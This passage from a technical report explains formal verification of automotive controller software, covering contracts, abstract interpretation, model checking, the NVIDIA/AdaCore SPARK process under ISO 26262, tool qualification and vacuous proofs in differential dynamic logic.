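The second invariant is that all entries processed so far lie between 0 and *max*. It holds before the first pass because no entries have been processed. Each pass adds one entry, which the limiter's contract guarantees is within the range. When the loop ends, *i* equals *n*, so the invariant covers the whole list. The proof fails if the first invariant uses `i < n` instead of `i <= n`, because *i* equals *n* after the last pass. The `loop variant` line gives a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero, which proves that the loop ends.

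A tool can avoid the need for loop invariants by copying the loop body once for each pass. GNATprove does this automatically for simple loops with at most 20 passes, according to AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants*. In his lecture *Formal Specification and Verification*, Beckert notes that a loop with 10,000 passes would need 10,001 copying steps, and that an unknown number of passes requires an invariant or another form of induction. Control software often has few loops that are difficult to handle this way. Amilon and colleagues report that the control modules in Scania's trucks typically have no unbounded loops or recursion.

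### Why proof function by function scales

When a verifier reaches a call to the limiter, it proves that the arguments satisfy the precondition and then relies on the postcondition, without examining the function's body. The limiter has three paths, so a program that calls it ten times in a row has 59,049 combinations of paths. The verifier examines the three paths once and uses the contract for all ten calls.

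Contracts also let people divide the work. If a programmer rewrites the body of the limiter but keeps its contract the same, only the limiter needs a new proof. AdaCore's *Proof of Functional Correctness* notes that a team can prove the calling function before anyone has written the function it calls.

The drawback is that the verifier can use only the information in the contract. In an example from a University of Edinburgh lecture, a function calls `Increment` twice. The verifier can show that the second call is safe only if the contract of `Increment` has a postcondition that describes the result of the first. Code outside the proof is a further risk. An unverified program could call the limiter with a request of 50,000, and the proof would neither prevent that call nor apply to it.

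### Abstract interpretation of the same function

An abstract interpreter calculates with ranges of values. With the input ranges from the contract, it would find the following for the limiter:

| After this line | Range |
|---|---|
| `total = request + slope` | *total* from −2,000 to 12,000 |
| `if (total < 0) return 0` | *total* from 0 to 12,000 |
| `if (total > max) return max` | *total* from 0 to 10,000 |
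| All three returns together | result from 0 to 10,000 |

Every sum fits in 32 bits, so overflow is impossible. Suppose the calling function divides the result by 1,000 and uses the quotient as an index into an array of eleven brake pressures, numbered 0 to 10. The analyser calculates that the index lies between 0 and 10, which rules out an access outside the array. If the caller also computes the braking effort as a percentage, `100 * result / max`, the analyser raises an alarm because `max` can be zero. This alarm is justified if the brakes can report zero remaining capacity.

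The analyser needs no contract for this, because the rules of C define what counts as a run-time error and an analysis of the whole program derives the limiter's input ranges from its callers. For loops, the analyser finds an invariant automatically by widening the ranges until another pass would not change them. But engineers have to supply ranges for values from outside the program, such as sensor readings. Otherwise the analyser has to allow for every value the type can hold, and it raises an overflow alarm on the first line.

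False alarms arise because the analyser stores a separate range for each variable and does not record how the variables depend on each other. Suppose the caller computes the spare braking capacity as `max - result` and uses it as an array index. The limiter's result never exceeds `max`, so the difference is never negative. But both variables range from 0 to 10,000, so the analyser concludes that the difference could be as low as −10,000. More precise analysers track relations between variables but take longer to run. MathWorks, which sells the analyser Polyspace, advises users that an overflow warning may come from one of the tool's assumptions rather than a real error. Users can then relax the assumption or record why the warning is harmless.

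More seriously, the analyser can miss a result that is in range but wrong. If the programmer types `return 0` instead of `return max`, the limiter releases the brakes whenever a request exceeds what they can deliver. Its result still lies between 0 and 10,000, so the analyser raises no alarm. A deductive verifier would reject the same code because it violates the last `ensures` line.

The two methods work well together. Baudin and colleagues suggest using Eva, Frama-C's abstract interpreter, to exclude the run-time errors that WP assumes do not occur.

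### Bounded model checking of C

A bounded model checker for C, such as CBMC, copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and turns the program into one formula that represents every variable as a sequence of bits. A solver then searches for inputs that violate an assertion or cause a run-time error. The formula models overflow exactly as it would occur on the processor, and the user doesn't have to supply invariants. The limiter has no loop, so the check covers all of its inputs. If the planner never sends more than 50 decelerations, 50 copies of the loop that processes them are enough, and the tool can confirm that no run needs a 51st iteration.

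The main loop of a controller runs for as long as the car is on, so a search limited to a fixed number of cycles cannot cover it completely. The fault in the brake monitor, for example, appears only if the search covers at least 256 cycles.

Engineers can remove the bound by checking a single cycle that starts from any state satisfying an invariant. This is a proof by induction, like the one for the repaired brake monitor, so someone has to find the invariant. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes earlier work in which the language model GPT-3.5 proposed loop invariants, CBMC checked them, and the counterexamples helped the model improve its next proposal.

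### Levels of assurance in SPARK

Teams rarely prove everything about a program. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* distinguishes five levels, which AdaCore developed with the defence and aerospace company Thales. The last column relates them to the aims of Part 6 of ISO 26262:

| Level | What the team establishes | Where AdaCore advises using it | Aim under ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset | As a step towards Bronze | Use of a safe language subset |
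| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised variables, no unintended access to global data | As much code as possible | Correct data flow |
| Silver | No run-time errors | Critical software by default | Robustness, for example against division by zero |
| Gold | Selected key properties | Code with particular safety or security properties | Compliance with selected safety requirements |
| Platinum | All functional requirements | The most critical parts only | Compliance with the full unit specification |

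A Silver proof of the limiter would exclude overflow. At Gold, the team might prove that the result never leaves the brakes' range. The version that returns 0 instead of *max* would pass at both levels, and only proving the complete contract, at Platinum, would exclude it. Anyone who calls a unit "SPARK-proved" in a safety argument should therefore state which properties the team proved.

AdaCore says that GNATprove typically proves 95 to 98 per cent of run-time checks automatically, leaving people to prove or justify the rest. The Silver and Gold levels use the same tool settings and differ only in their contracts. Platinum is rare and usually covers small parts of an application, because its contracts are longer and some proofs need manual work.

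ISO 26262 also calls for confidence that a unit does nothing unintended. The Platinum level comes closest to providing this, but NVIDIA still manually checks that the requirements are complete and inspects the code, even for fully proved units. None of the five levels shows that a unit has enough processor time and memory.

### Language models as authors of contracts and code

Writing contracts takes much of the effort in deductive verification, and language models can now do a large part of it. In the system by Zhou and colleagues, a static analysis first extracts the arithmetic, loops and return values from a C program. A language model then uses these to write the ACSL contract, Frama-C tries to prove it, and the model revises the contract if the proof fails. With Gemini 3, the system produced contracts for 98 per cent of 604 programs and achieved a full-proof rate of 96 per cent. Without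 the static analysis, the full-proof rate was considerably lower for all four models tested.

These figures measure whether the contract agrees with the code, which is not enough for safety. The system instructs the model to turn each path through the function into a postcondition, so for the limiter that releases the brakes, the model could write that the result is 0 when the sum exceeds *max*, and Frama-C would prove it. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found GPT-4 could often distinguish intended behaviour from quirks of the code, but "often" is weak evidence at ASIL D. Generated contracts are more useful for preconditions against run-time errors and for loop invariants, where a wrong suggestion makes the proof fail or adds a visible requirement for the caller.

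It is safer for people to write the contract and a language model to write the code, because the proof then compares the code with an independent statement of what it should do. In preliminary experiments by Amilon and colleagues, two language models wrote code for truck software from such specifications, and the code passed every check. *CASP* (2025) cautions that earlier studies of this approach used too few programs to support strong conclusions.

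Even a correct contract leaves freedom that an untrusted author of the code could misuse. A version of the limiter could call a function in another module that resets a diagnostic record, and WP could still prove that the limiter meets its contract if the call did not affect anything the contract mentions. Amilon and colleagues therefore drew up 17 rules for how modules interact, partly because language models had broken such rules in earlier experiments. Each module has an additional contract listing which outside functions the module may call and in what order, and a new Frama-C plug-in checks some of the rules. They tried the method on two modules from Scania trucks.

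### Floating-point numbers, concurrency and timing

Many controllers calculate with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Suppose a clock stores seconds as a 32-bit floating-point number and adds 0.01 every cycle. At 262,144 seconds, about three days, neighbouring floating-point numbers are so far apart that adding 0.01 no longer changes the value, and the clock stops. A proof that treats the values as exact real numbers would show that the clock always advances.

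WP offers such a real-number model, but Baudin and colleagues describe it as completely unsound for C. As of July 2026, WP's accurate floating-point model still provides very little support for automatic solvers. GNATprove's solvers also have difficulty with floating-point numbers and integer division. The process in NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* avoids the problem by banning floating-point code unless reviewers approve an exception. The limiter avoids it by using whole millimetres per second squared, but converting an existing controller to integers takes work and introduces rounding and overflow problems.

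When tasks run concurrently, a proof can't assume that a function's data stays unchanged while the function runs. If the limiter read *max* from a shared variable, another task could lower the value from 10,000 to 6,000 just after the comparison, and the limiter would return 9,000, which is above the new limit. A WP proof that treats the function as running alone would not reveal this error. SPARK can exclude deadlocks and unprotected access to shared data, but only in programs that follow one of two sets of restrictions on parallel tasks. Each of Scania's modules runs sequentially, so the problem does not arise within a module.

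Function contracts do not normally limit how long a function takes. Teams check running time with separate tools that analyse the compiled program for a particular processor. New Eagle's *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists one such tool for the longest possible running time and another for the largest possible stack use. Requirements about sequences of events, such as "the backup engages after three missing messages", are also awkward to write as contracts. Programmers usually have to add variables, used only in the proof, that record what happened in earlier cycles.

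### Code generated from control diagrams

Engineers often draw a controller as a block diagram and let a tool generate the C code. The generated code has no contracts, and the generator may overwrite any that engineers add by hand. Frama-C can read contracts from separate files, which the generator won't overwrite, but engineers have to revise them if the generator changes the names or structure of the functions.

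Abstract interpretation is easier to apply because it doesn't need contracts. AbsInt recommends analysing the generated code and carrying the results back to the diagram, since the code determines what the car will do. The engineer can then trace an alarm about a division in the C code to the block that produced the division. The team still needs a specification that does not come from the diagram to prove that the diagram computes the right braking value.

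## When may a proof replace a test, and who checks the prover?

A proof that a unit meets its contract covers every permitted input, including any that a tester would have chosen. ISO 26262 allows a team to omit tests on these grounds, but the team has to write the justification itself. NVIDIA and AdaCore published such a justification in June 2025. Their process drops most unit tests for proved code and relies more on the prover and the compiler, so a team using it needs stronger evidence that both tools work.

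### The NVIDIA process

DriveOS is NVIDIA's operating system and supporting software for computers that run autonomous vehicle applications. Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* (2025) reports that NVIDIA chose Ada and its SPARK subset for some of the components. Sundaram's *Maximum Security Vision*, an older post on the company's blog, mentions "certain firmware elements". These are parts of the platform that driving functions run on, not a planner or a steering controller.

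eeNews Europe's *Nvidia drives Ada and SPARK into driverless cars* reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified DriveOS to ASIL D on NVIDIA's Orin chip in January 2025. NVIDIA stated more cautiously that DriveOS 6.0 conforms to ASIL D "upon certification release". The certificate applies to the operating system as a whole and does not show that NVIDIA proved every component.

TÜV SÜD also reviewed the first version of the published process. NVIDIA's *Introduction* warns that this review does not guarantee TÜV SÜD's acceptance or endorsement, and that later edits may not receive the same review. The document is meant to give other companies a starting point to adapt, and does not describe how either company currently works internally.

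The process applies to single software units at any level up to ASIL D. A team can prove all of a unit's requirements, some of them or none, and test the rest. It leaves out several subjects that matter for driving software:

- the software architecture
- concurrency
- safety analysis, including the search for faults that could defeat two channels at once
- units that mix Ada with C, C++ or assembly language

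Another limit is that NVIDIA's *Integration Verification* assumes no availability requirement (a requirement that the software keep running) is rated above ASIL B. The brake monitor violates this assumption because it has to request the backup path after three missing messages. If the monitor crashes during an outage, the backup never engages, so the requirement to keep running inherits ASIL D. The team would have to add protection against stack overflow or a way to recover from it. NVIDIA notes that safety software usually relies on redundancy to limit the amount of code with high availability requirements.

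### One requirement, from contract to proof

Suppose a team writes the brake monitor according to this process. It starts with a specification file that contains the contract but no code:

```ada
type Missing is range 0 .. 3;

procedure Update
  (Arrived : Boolean;
   Count   : in out Missing;
   Backup  : out Boolean)
with
  Global => null,
  Always_Terminates,
  Post =>
    Count = (if Arrived then 0
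             elsif Count'Old < 3 then Count'Old + 1
             else 3)
    and then Backup = (Count = 3);
--  When called, Update shall return within 1 millisecond.
```

`Global => null` forbids the procedure from using global variables, and `Count'Old` is the count before the call. `Always_Terminates` requires the procedure to finish, but SPARK has no contract for how long it may take. The team therefore writes the time limit as a comment, in semi-formal notation at ASIL C and D. If only part of a requirement fits into a contract, NVIDIA's *Unit Requirements in ADS Files* requires the team to split the requirement in two.

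The requirement then goes through three checks.

1. **Consistency.** Before anyone writes the code, the compiler and GNATprove check that the contract fits the declared types and data. They cannot prove much at this stage. If two postconditions contradict each other, the conflict appears later, when no code can satisfy both.
2. **Review.** Someone other than the author compares the contract with the requirement it came from and judges whether it is correct, complete and necessary. For the monitor, the reviewer has to notice that the contract describes one cycle, while the requirement concerns three messages in a row. The two agree only if the count starts at zero and the calling code passes it back unchanged in every cycle.
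3. **Proof.** Once the code exists, an engineer deletes all earlier results, so that nothing out of date can slip in, and runs GNATprove. The unit passes only if there are no errors, no warnings and no unproved checks.

The original monitor would fail the third check because its count wraps around at 256 instead of staying between 0 and 3. GNATprove cannot help with the second check, because it can prove that code meets its contract even when the contract is wrong. The reviewer may be a colleague from the author's own team.

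When engineers know that code is correct but cannot get GNATprove to prove it, they can insert an assumption or mark a message as a false alarm. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification* requires a reviewer to find the explanation for each exception convincing and to agree that there was no straightforward way to avoid it. The team must also write tests to support each exception. These checks matter because one false assumption can make GNATprove accept anything that follows it.

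### Which activities disappear

The process treats proved requirements very differently from the others:

| Activity | Proved requirement | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests derived from the requirement, including boundary values | No | Yes |
| Interface tests | No | Yes |
| Trace links from the requirement to design and code | No | Yes |
| Limit on the complexity of the code | Not for proved code | Yes, with reviewed exceptions |
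| Structural coverage | Not for fully proved subprograms | Depends on the adjusted ASIL |
| Review of the requirement by people | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection for unintended functions | Yes | Yes |
| Coding rules and stack use | Yes | Yes |
| Integration tests | Yes | Yes |

The case for replacing tests with proof is strong in the first two rows. A test of the monitor with three missing messages checks one case of a relation that the proof establishes for every input. Interface tests are meant to detect mismatches between a unit and its callers, and GNATprove finds these if it also verifies the callers against the contract.

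Structural coverage is less straightforward. NVIDIA argues that GNATprove replaces it because the tool fully covers every formal requirement. ISO 26262 only recommends its coverage measures, so NVIDIA treats this as an alternative rather than a deviation. But the team then needs another way to find code that serves no requirement, as it would under the aviation supplement DO-333. Citing the aviation paper *Testing or Formal Verification*, NVIDIA combines inspection with contracts that describe every change to data and an explicit list of the outside variables that a procedure may use. This works well for the monitor, because the contract fixes both outputs and `Global => null` rules out other effects on the program's variables.

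Units that mix SPARK with ordinary Ada need another safeguard, because the unproved part could break a contract the proof relies on. The team therefore runs its remaining tests a second time, with the contracts compiled into the program as run-time checks and uninitialised variables filled with invalid values. A test fails if any check fails. Reusing the contracts also makes tests easier to write, since they already define the correct result.

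### The cleanliness-adjusted ASIL

The coverage a unit needs depends on what the team left unproved. NVIDIA's *Terminology* calls a unit "clean" if it contains nothing that needs special manual review, such as an assumption, a suppressed message or a section with proof switched off. A clean unit's cleanliness-adjusted ASIL is the highest ASIL among its non-formal safety requirements, or QM if it has none. A unit that is not clean keeps its original ASIL.

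For a unit developed to ASIL D, the results could be as follows:

| Unit | Adjusted ASIL | Coverage the tests must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, every safety requirement proved | QM | None |
| Clean, with one unproved ASIL B requirement | B | Statements and decisions |
| Clean, with one unproved ASIL D requirement | D | Statements and MC/DC |
| Every requirement proved, but one assumption about the hardware | D | Statements and MC/DC |

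The adjustment changes only how rigorously the unit is verified. The unit still has to meet its ASIL D requirements, and safety analysis still uses those requirements' real ratings.

The brake monitor falls into the third row. Its time limit comes from an ASIL D requirement and has no contract, so the whole unit stays at D even though GNATprove has proved all its logic. Many control units have such limits, which teams following the process should record as unit requirements. The reduction in required coverage will therefore often be smaller for driving controllers than for code without real-time requirements. Keeping the monitor at D adds little work, because a single short test achieves full MC/DC.

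Tests often leave gaps in coverage. For an adjusted level up to C, the team may justify a gap, for example by arguing that the code never runs in a situation that affects safety. At level D, NVIDIA accepts a justification only if the code belongs to a fully proved subprogram or is strictly necessary for GNATprove to complete a proof. Otherwise the team has to improve the tests, add missing detail to the design or remove the code. If normal inputs cannot reach the code, the team can use fault injection, deliberately altering the unit so that a test reaches it.

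The team has to measure MC/DC for the fourth kind of unit in the table, but this rule lets them dismiss a coverage gap inside a subprogram if all of that subprogram's requirements are proved.

### What the dropped tests would also have checked

GNATprove analyses source code, but the car runs a binary on a processor. A unit test that runs on the car's own computer incidentally also checks the compiler, the linker and the chip. If a proof replaces that test, a fault in any of these can remain hidden until later.

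When a proof replaces unit tests, tests at the next levels can still catch some compiler errors. NVIDIA requires integration tests of a program built with the same compiler settings as the product, and ISO 26262 separately calls for tests of the complete embedded software in its target environment. These tests are good at exposing an error that affects every use of an instruction, but they can miss one that depends on rare values, which is harder to trigger in a complete program than in an isolated unit. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a small set of tests for each proved unit, run them on the target, and check the results against the unit's contract. They would check the compiler's translation, since the proof has already dealt with the logic.

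A proof also assumes that the processor executes every instruction correctly and that memory keeps its contents. Suppose two programmers write the monitor's counting step differently:

```ada
if Count < 3 then Count := Count + 1; else Count := 3; end if;

if Count /= 3 then Count := Count + 1; end if;
```

GNATprove can prove both versions, because they behave identically for every count from 0 to 3. If a cosmic ray flips a bit during an outage and changes the stored 3 to 7, the first version corrects the count in the next cycle, but the second counts up from 7. If the count occupies one byte and wraps from 255 to 0, it takes 252 cycles to reach 3 again, and the monitor withdraws its request for about two and a half seconds.

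Ada's normal run-time checks would catch the second version when it tried to store 8. But under the process, a team may switch these checks off in proved code, on the grounds that they can never fail there. The checks stay on in unproved code to limit the damage from stray memory writes. Fault injection could also reveal the difference between the two versions. ISO 26262 highly recommends it at ASIL D, but the process uses it only to close gaps in coverage, so a fully proved unit never undergoes it.

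The hardware must therefore handle random faults. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flipped bit. In a lockstep processor, two cores execute the same instructions and a comparator raises an alarm if their results differ. A watchdog restarts a program that stops responding. Such mechanisms are common in automotive chips for high ASILs and work well against random faults. They offer little protection against an error in the chip's design, because both cores in a lockstep pair would produce the same wrong result.

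A team that relies on a proof should therefore name the mechanisms that protect the unit's memory and processor. It should also leave the run-time checks on where there is time to run them, since they add little overhead and do not depend on the proof.

### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

Clause 11 of Part 8 deals with errors in the tools themselves. The team describes how it uses each tool and answers two questions.

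The first concerns tool impact (TI). The rating is TI1 if the team can argue that no malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or let one go unnoticed. Otherwise it is TI2. The second concerns tool error detection (TD), and asks how confident the team is that it would prevent or notice such a malfunction. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 low. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

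| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other levels, the standard lists four methods and recommends them according to the ASIL of the software. As in the tables for unit verification, ++ is a stronger recommendation than +:

| Qualification method | TCL2 at ASIL A to C, or TCL3 at ASIL A and B | TCL2 at ASIL D, or TCL3 at ASIL C and D |
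|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | ++ |
| Development according to a safety standard | + | ++ |

At ASIL D, a tool's good record in earlier projects is weaker evidence than validation, which tests the tool against its specified requirements and examines how it behaves when it fails. The BMW team did something similar when it planted errors in its model to see whether NuSMV would report them.

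NVIDIA's *Software Tool Usage Analysis* applies the scheme to every tool in the process. It rates all of them TI2, so the differences come from error detection:

| Tool | Task | TD | TCL | Reason for the TD rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNATprove | Proves contracts | 3 | 3 | It replaces unit tests that might have exposed its errors |
| GPRbuild | Runs the compiler | 3 | 3 | Same reason |
| GNATcoverage | Measures coverage | 3 | 3 | Unit tests often have gaps that only coverage reveals |
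| GNATstack | Estimates stack use | 2 | 2 | Integration tests give some protection |
| CodePeer | Looks for likely errors in unproved code | 1 | 1 | Inspectors have to look for the same errors anyway |
| GNATstub | Generates empty code templates | 1 | 1 | Later verification covers the code whatever its origin |

The entry for GPRbuild shows that replacing tests with proof can change the requirements on another tool. With a full set of unit tests on the binary, the team might have argued for a better detection rating for the compiler. Once proof replaces those tests, the team has to assume that a compiler error will go unnoticed.

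CodePeer does not guarantee that it will find every error, so nobody may rely on it and it needs no qualification. GNATprove is the better verifier, but it needs the most demanding qualification evidence because engineers stop looking for errors where it has reported success. A tool confidence level (TCL) applies to a particular use of a tool, so an engineer who runs GNATprove but keeps all the tests and inspections could justify a lower TCL.

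According to AdaCore's *High Assurance Software Solutions for the Automotive Industry*, its GNAT Pro compiler and SPARK Pro, the product that includes GNATprove, are both qualified for use at TCL3. Qualification is evidence of careful development and testing, but a qualified tool can still contain errors. Qualification also does not cover every tool that turns source code into the software in the car. NVIDIA's *Requirements Concerning Tool Switches* excludes the assembler, the linker and the binder, which arranges the start-up order of an Ada program.

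### A compiler with its own proof

CompCert, a C compiler, offers stronger evidence than tests. Its developers, led by Xavier Leroy, used the theorem prover Rocq to prove that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. If the source program never does anything undefined, such as reading outside an array, the compiled program's visible behavior is one the source program allows.

A sound analyser can establish the condition about undefined behaviour, and CompCert can then extend proofs of the program's contracts to the assembly code. However, the verifier and the compiler each use their own mathematical description of C, and a difference between the two could invalidate the combined argument. The Verified Software Toolchain, from Princeton University, avoids this problem by proving C programs in Rocq against CompCert's own description, but it requires much more manual work than Frama-C.

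Random testing supports CompCert's correctness theorem. In 2011, Yang, Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding errors in every C compiler they tested with randomly generated programs. CompCert's errors were in parts that its proof did not cover, while other compilers also had errors in their optimisation stages, which the proof does cover in CompCert.

CompCert only partly solves the problem for a SPARK team because it does not compile Ada. AdaCore sells a generator that turns SPARK code into C, which CompCert could then compile, but the translation to C has not been proved correct. CompCert's own proof also covers compilation only as far as assembly language, and so excludes the assembler and linker that produce the binary.

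Another approach is to check the result of each compilation. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel used a tool that proves that the compiled binary matches the verified C code, so they did not have to trust the compiler, assembler or linker. The check must succeed again after every change to the program or compiler settings, and heavy optimisation makes it harder. It therefore suits a small, stable component better than a large program that changes weekly.

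### How GNATprove could wrongly report success

If GNATprove fails to prove correct code, engineers lose time, but if it accepts faulty code, the fault may reach the car. The process therefore requires qualification to show that GNATprove has no false negatives, meaning that it reports every violated contract and run-time error, provided that its assumptions hold. The process is more lenient about options that cannot cause a false negative. For example, NVIDIA permits counterexamples, although the feature is unqualified, because a misleading counterexample can appear only after verification has failed.

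GNATprove is a chain of programs, as AdaCore's *SPARK Architecture, Quality Assurance and Maturity* describes. A front end reads the Ada code. A component called GNAT2Why translates it into the language of Why3, a verification platform from the French research institute Inria. Why3 produces logical formulas and passes them to automatic solvers. An error at any stage could produce a false success:

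| Stage | Possible error | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | It misreads the program or the contract | The same front end has long served the GNAT compiler |
| GNAT2Why | It translates a rule of Ada wrongly | A dedicated test suite exercises over 95 per cent of its statements |
| Basic theories of numbers and data | Two rules contradict each other, so everything becomes provable | Developers constructed models of the theories in Rocq |
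| Why3 | It leaves out a case | Other verifiers, including Frama-C, also use it |
| Solvers | One declares a false formula proved | The process restricts which solvers a team may use |

Because the prover and the compiler share a front end, they interpret an unusual construct in the same way, even if that interpretation is wrong, so the proof still describes the program that the car runs. However, the front end also interprets the contract, and an error there may mean that the proof concerns a requirement nobody intended.

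AdaCore runs a main suite of 3,600 tests on SPARK. With each release, it also publishes a list of known problems, marking those that could hide a fault in a program and explaining how users can tell whether they are affected. The list is evidence that such errors occur, and it gives an assessor something specific to ask about. The process requires teams to check their code against the list.

Outside developers wrote the solvers and most of Why3, so AdaCore cannot control how they work, but it tests each new version before including it. NVIDIA allows three qualified solvers, Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3, and bars a fourth, Colibri. The ban is a practical drawback because Colibri won a competition category for floating-point formulas in 2018, and the other solvers are weak at floating-point arithmetic.

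Users can cause a false success too. If a procedure has a precondition that no caller can satisfy, any code in its body meets the contract, because that code can never run. GNATprove has an option, which researchers call a smoke detector, that warns about such contradictions. NVIDIA's list of permitted options does not include it, so engineers cannot use it in the official run. They can still use it during development, and it would be careless to leave it off there.

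The guarantee also depends on assumptions that GNATprove does not check. NVIDIA goes through them one by one and assigns each to a step of the process:

| GNATprove assumes that | How the process deals with it |
|---|---|
| The program never runs out of memory | It bans dynamic allocation where a procedure has to return, and checks stack use |
| Values from hardware are valid for their type | Reviewers examine the cases that GNATprove flags |
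| Unproved Ada code keeps its contracts | Reviewers check it, and tests run with contracts switched on |
| Parallel tasks do not interfere with each other | It leaves this to the software architecture |
| Proof and compilation use the same settings | Both tools read them from one project file |

The second row matters for every controller that reads a sensor. If a faulty sensor returns a value outside the declared range, the proofs that depend on it no longer apply, so the program has to check the raw value before using it. The fourth row is the most serious omission for driving software, where many tasks typically share data. That problem is left to a document outside the scope of the process.

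The list of assumptions also goes out of date, because new language features can bring new assumptions. NVIDIA checked it against version 24.1 of the SPARK documentation in May 2024, but the bibliography refers to the guide for version 25.1. A team therefore has to compare the list with the release it uses.

### Small kernels and proof certificates

Some theorem provers reduce how much software people have to trust. In Isabelle and Rocq, a kernel checks every proof. The kernel is a small program that implements only the basic rules of the logic, and it rejects any invalid proof that an error in the proof search produces. KeYmaera X follows the same principle with a core of about 1,700 lines. A solver such as Z3 has hundreds of thousands of lines, and an error in any of them could make it wrongly report success.

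Even these provers can depend on trusted software outside their small kernels. KeYmaera X normally accepts the Wolfram Engine's results for real arithmetic, so the trusted software in the braking proof includes a large commercial algebra system.

Automatic solvers can provide a similar safeguard by writing a certificate, a complete record of the steps that led to their answer, which a separate program then checks. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be short, and researchers have proved some checkers correct. Certificates are routine for solvers that work on formulas whose variables are all either true or false, like those from a bounded model checker. They are harder to produce for formulas that combine integers, arrays and statements about all elements of a list. The solver cvc5 can produce them for many such formulas, but GNATprove accepts a solver's answer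 without one.

Under ISO 26262, a certificate would improve the solver's error detection rating. If an independent checker examined every result, a team could argue that the checker would detect a solver's mistake, which would give the solver TD1 and therefore TCL1. Qualification would then focus on the checker, which has a few thousand lines of code and is far easier to validate than a solver. NVIDIA already reasons this way about GNATstub, whose output goes through full verification.

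A certificate shows only that a formula is true. The front end, GNAT2Why and Why3, must still translate the Ada program and its contract into that formula correctly. If GNAT2Why left out an overflow check, the solver would correctly prove the remaining formulas and the checker would confirm every step. Requiring two solvers to return the same result would not catch the omission, since both receive their formulas from the same translator. Until SPARK has a verified translator, the most useful tests of GNATprove are therefore programs with known errors, because they exercise the whole chain from source code to verdict.

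## How can a controller be proved safe and still be dangerous?

A car with a controller that has been proved safe can still crash, even if the prover, the compiler and the processor work correctly. The model may exclude the dangerous situations, the specification may omit something that matters, or the road may differ from the model.

### A proof that holds for the wrong reason

Every model of a driving controller needs assumptions about the surroundings, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. In differential dynamic logic (dL), the safety theorem does not cover runs that violate these assumptions, so it covers fewer runs as the assumptions become stricter.

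In the worst case, the assumptions contradict each other. One engineer might limit the model to obstacles within the sensor's range of 40 metres, while another requires every obstacle to be at least 50 metres away. No obstacle position meets both conditions, so the modelled car can never complete a cycle. KeYmaera X would then accept a vacuous safety proof for any controller, even one that always accelerates, because the theorem covers only a car that has not yet set off.

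Engineers can detect this by also proving that at least one run completes a cycle. The formula [α] *P* means that *P* holds after every run of the program α, while ⟨α⟩ *P* means that *P* holds after at least one.

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe two subtler errors that this check misses. Their example is a safety controller that accepts or overrides the acceleration a planner requests. In one faulty version, it accepts any request as long as the car cannot reach the obstacle within the next cycle:

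*m* − *x* ≥ ε*v* + *A*ε²/2

This test omits the distance the car needs to brake afterwards. In the model, the obstacle can move to a new place in every cycle, as long as the car can still stop before reaching it.

A stationary car is one metre from an obstacle. Its controller has a one-second cycle, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s². The car can travel at most one metre in the next cycle, so the controller accepts a request to accelerate at 1.8 m/s². One second later, the car has travelled 90 centimetres and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 54 centimetres to stop, but the obstacle is 10 centimetres away.

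KeYmaera X nevertheless proves this controller safe. The model requires the obstacle to be at least 54 centimetres away in the next cycle, which excludes the run in which the obstacle stays where it was. The proof therefore covers only runs in which the obstacle moves out of the way. Here the controller itself caused the situation that the assumption excludes. The assumption still looks reasonable because it excludes only situations in which no controller could help.

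The other faulty version assumes, too strongly, that the planner never makes the car travel further in one cycle than its braking distance. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If an obstacle is exactly 10 metres away, the planner may still hold its speed for one second, which takes the car up to the obstacle but not past it. The model then has to move the obstacle further away. The safety property holds whatever the safety controller does, so the proof would succeed even without the controller.

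### Two extra conditions

Both proofs use the weak invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle. Selvaraj and colleagues formulated an additional condition for each error and used KeYmaera X to prove that the conditions exclude the errors.

For the obstacle that moves away, the engineer specifies which changes the surroundings must always be free to make, such as the obstacle staying still. The condition is then

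*J* ∧ *R*(*m*, *m*⁺) → ⟨*env*⟩ (*m* = *m*⁺)

where *J* is the invariant, *R*(*m*, *m*⁺) means that the obstacle should be free to go from *m* to *m*⁺, and *env* is the part of the model that chooses its position. The car 10 centimetres from the obstacle satisfies the weak invariant, but the model does not let the obstacle stay there, so the condition fails. A stronger invariant, that the car can still stop in time, satisfies the condition. The faulty controller does not preserve this invariant, so the proof fails, as it should.

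To rule out a superfluous safety controller, the engineer has to show that there is some state that satisfies the invariant but from which the planner and the car's motion can violate it if the safety controller is absent.

| Model | Invariant | Usual proof | Proof with the extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller ignores braking distance | Has not passed the obstacle | Succeeds | Fails |
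| Controller ignores braking distance | Can still stop | Fails | Fails |
| Planner assumed to be careful | Has not passed the obstacle | Succeeds | Fails |
| Corrected model | Has not passed the obstacle | Succeeds | Fails |
| Corrected model | Can still stop | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The fourth row is a false alarm, because the controller is correct and only the invariant is too weak. This wastes some of the engineer's time but does not endanger anyone. A more serious limit is that a person has to choose the changes in *R*. If nobody considers that a pedestrian might turn back, the condition will not reveal a model that leaves out that possibility.

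These errors matter more now that language models can propose invariants for KeYmaera X. A search that stops at the first successful proof would accept the weak invariant. The resulting theorem would be true, but it would not show that the car can stop for a stationary obstacle. An automated search should also have to prove the extra conditions.

### Requirements that leave something out

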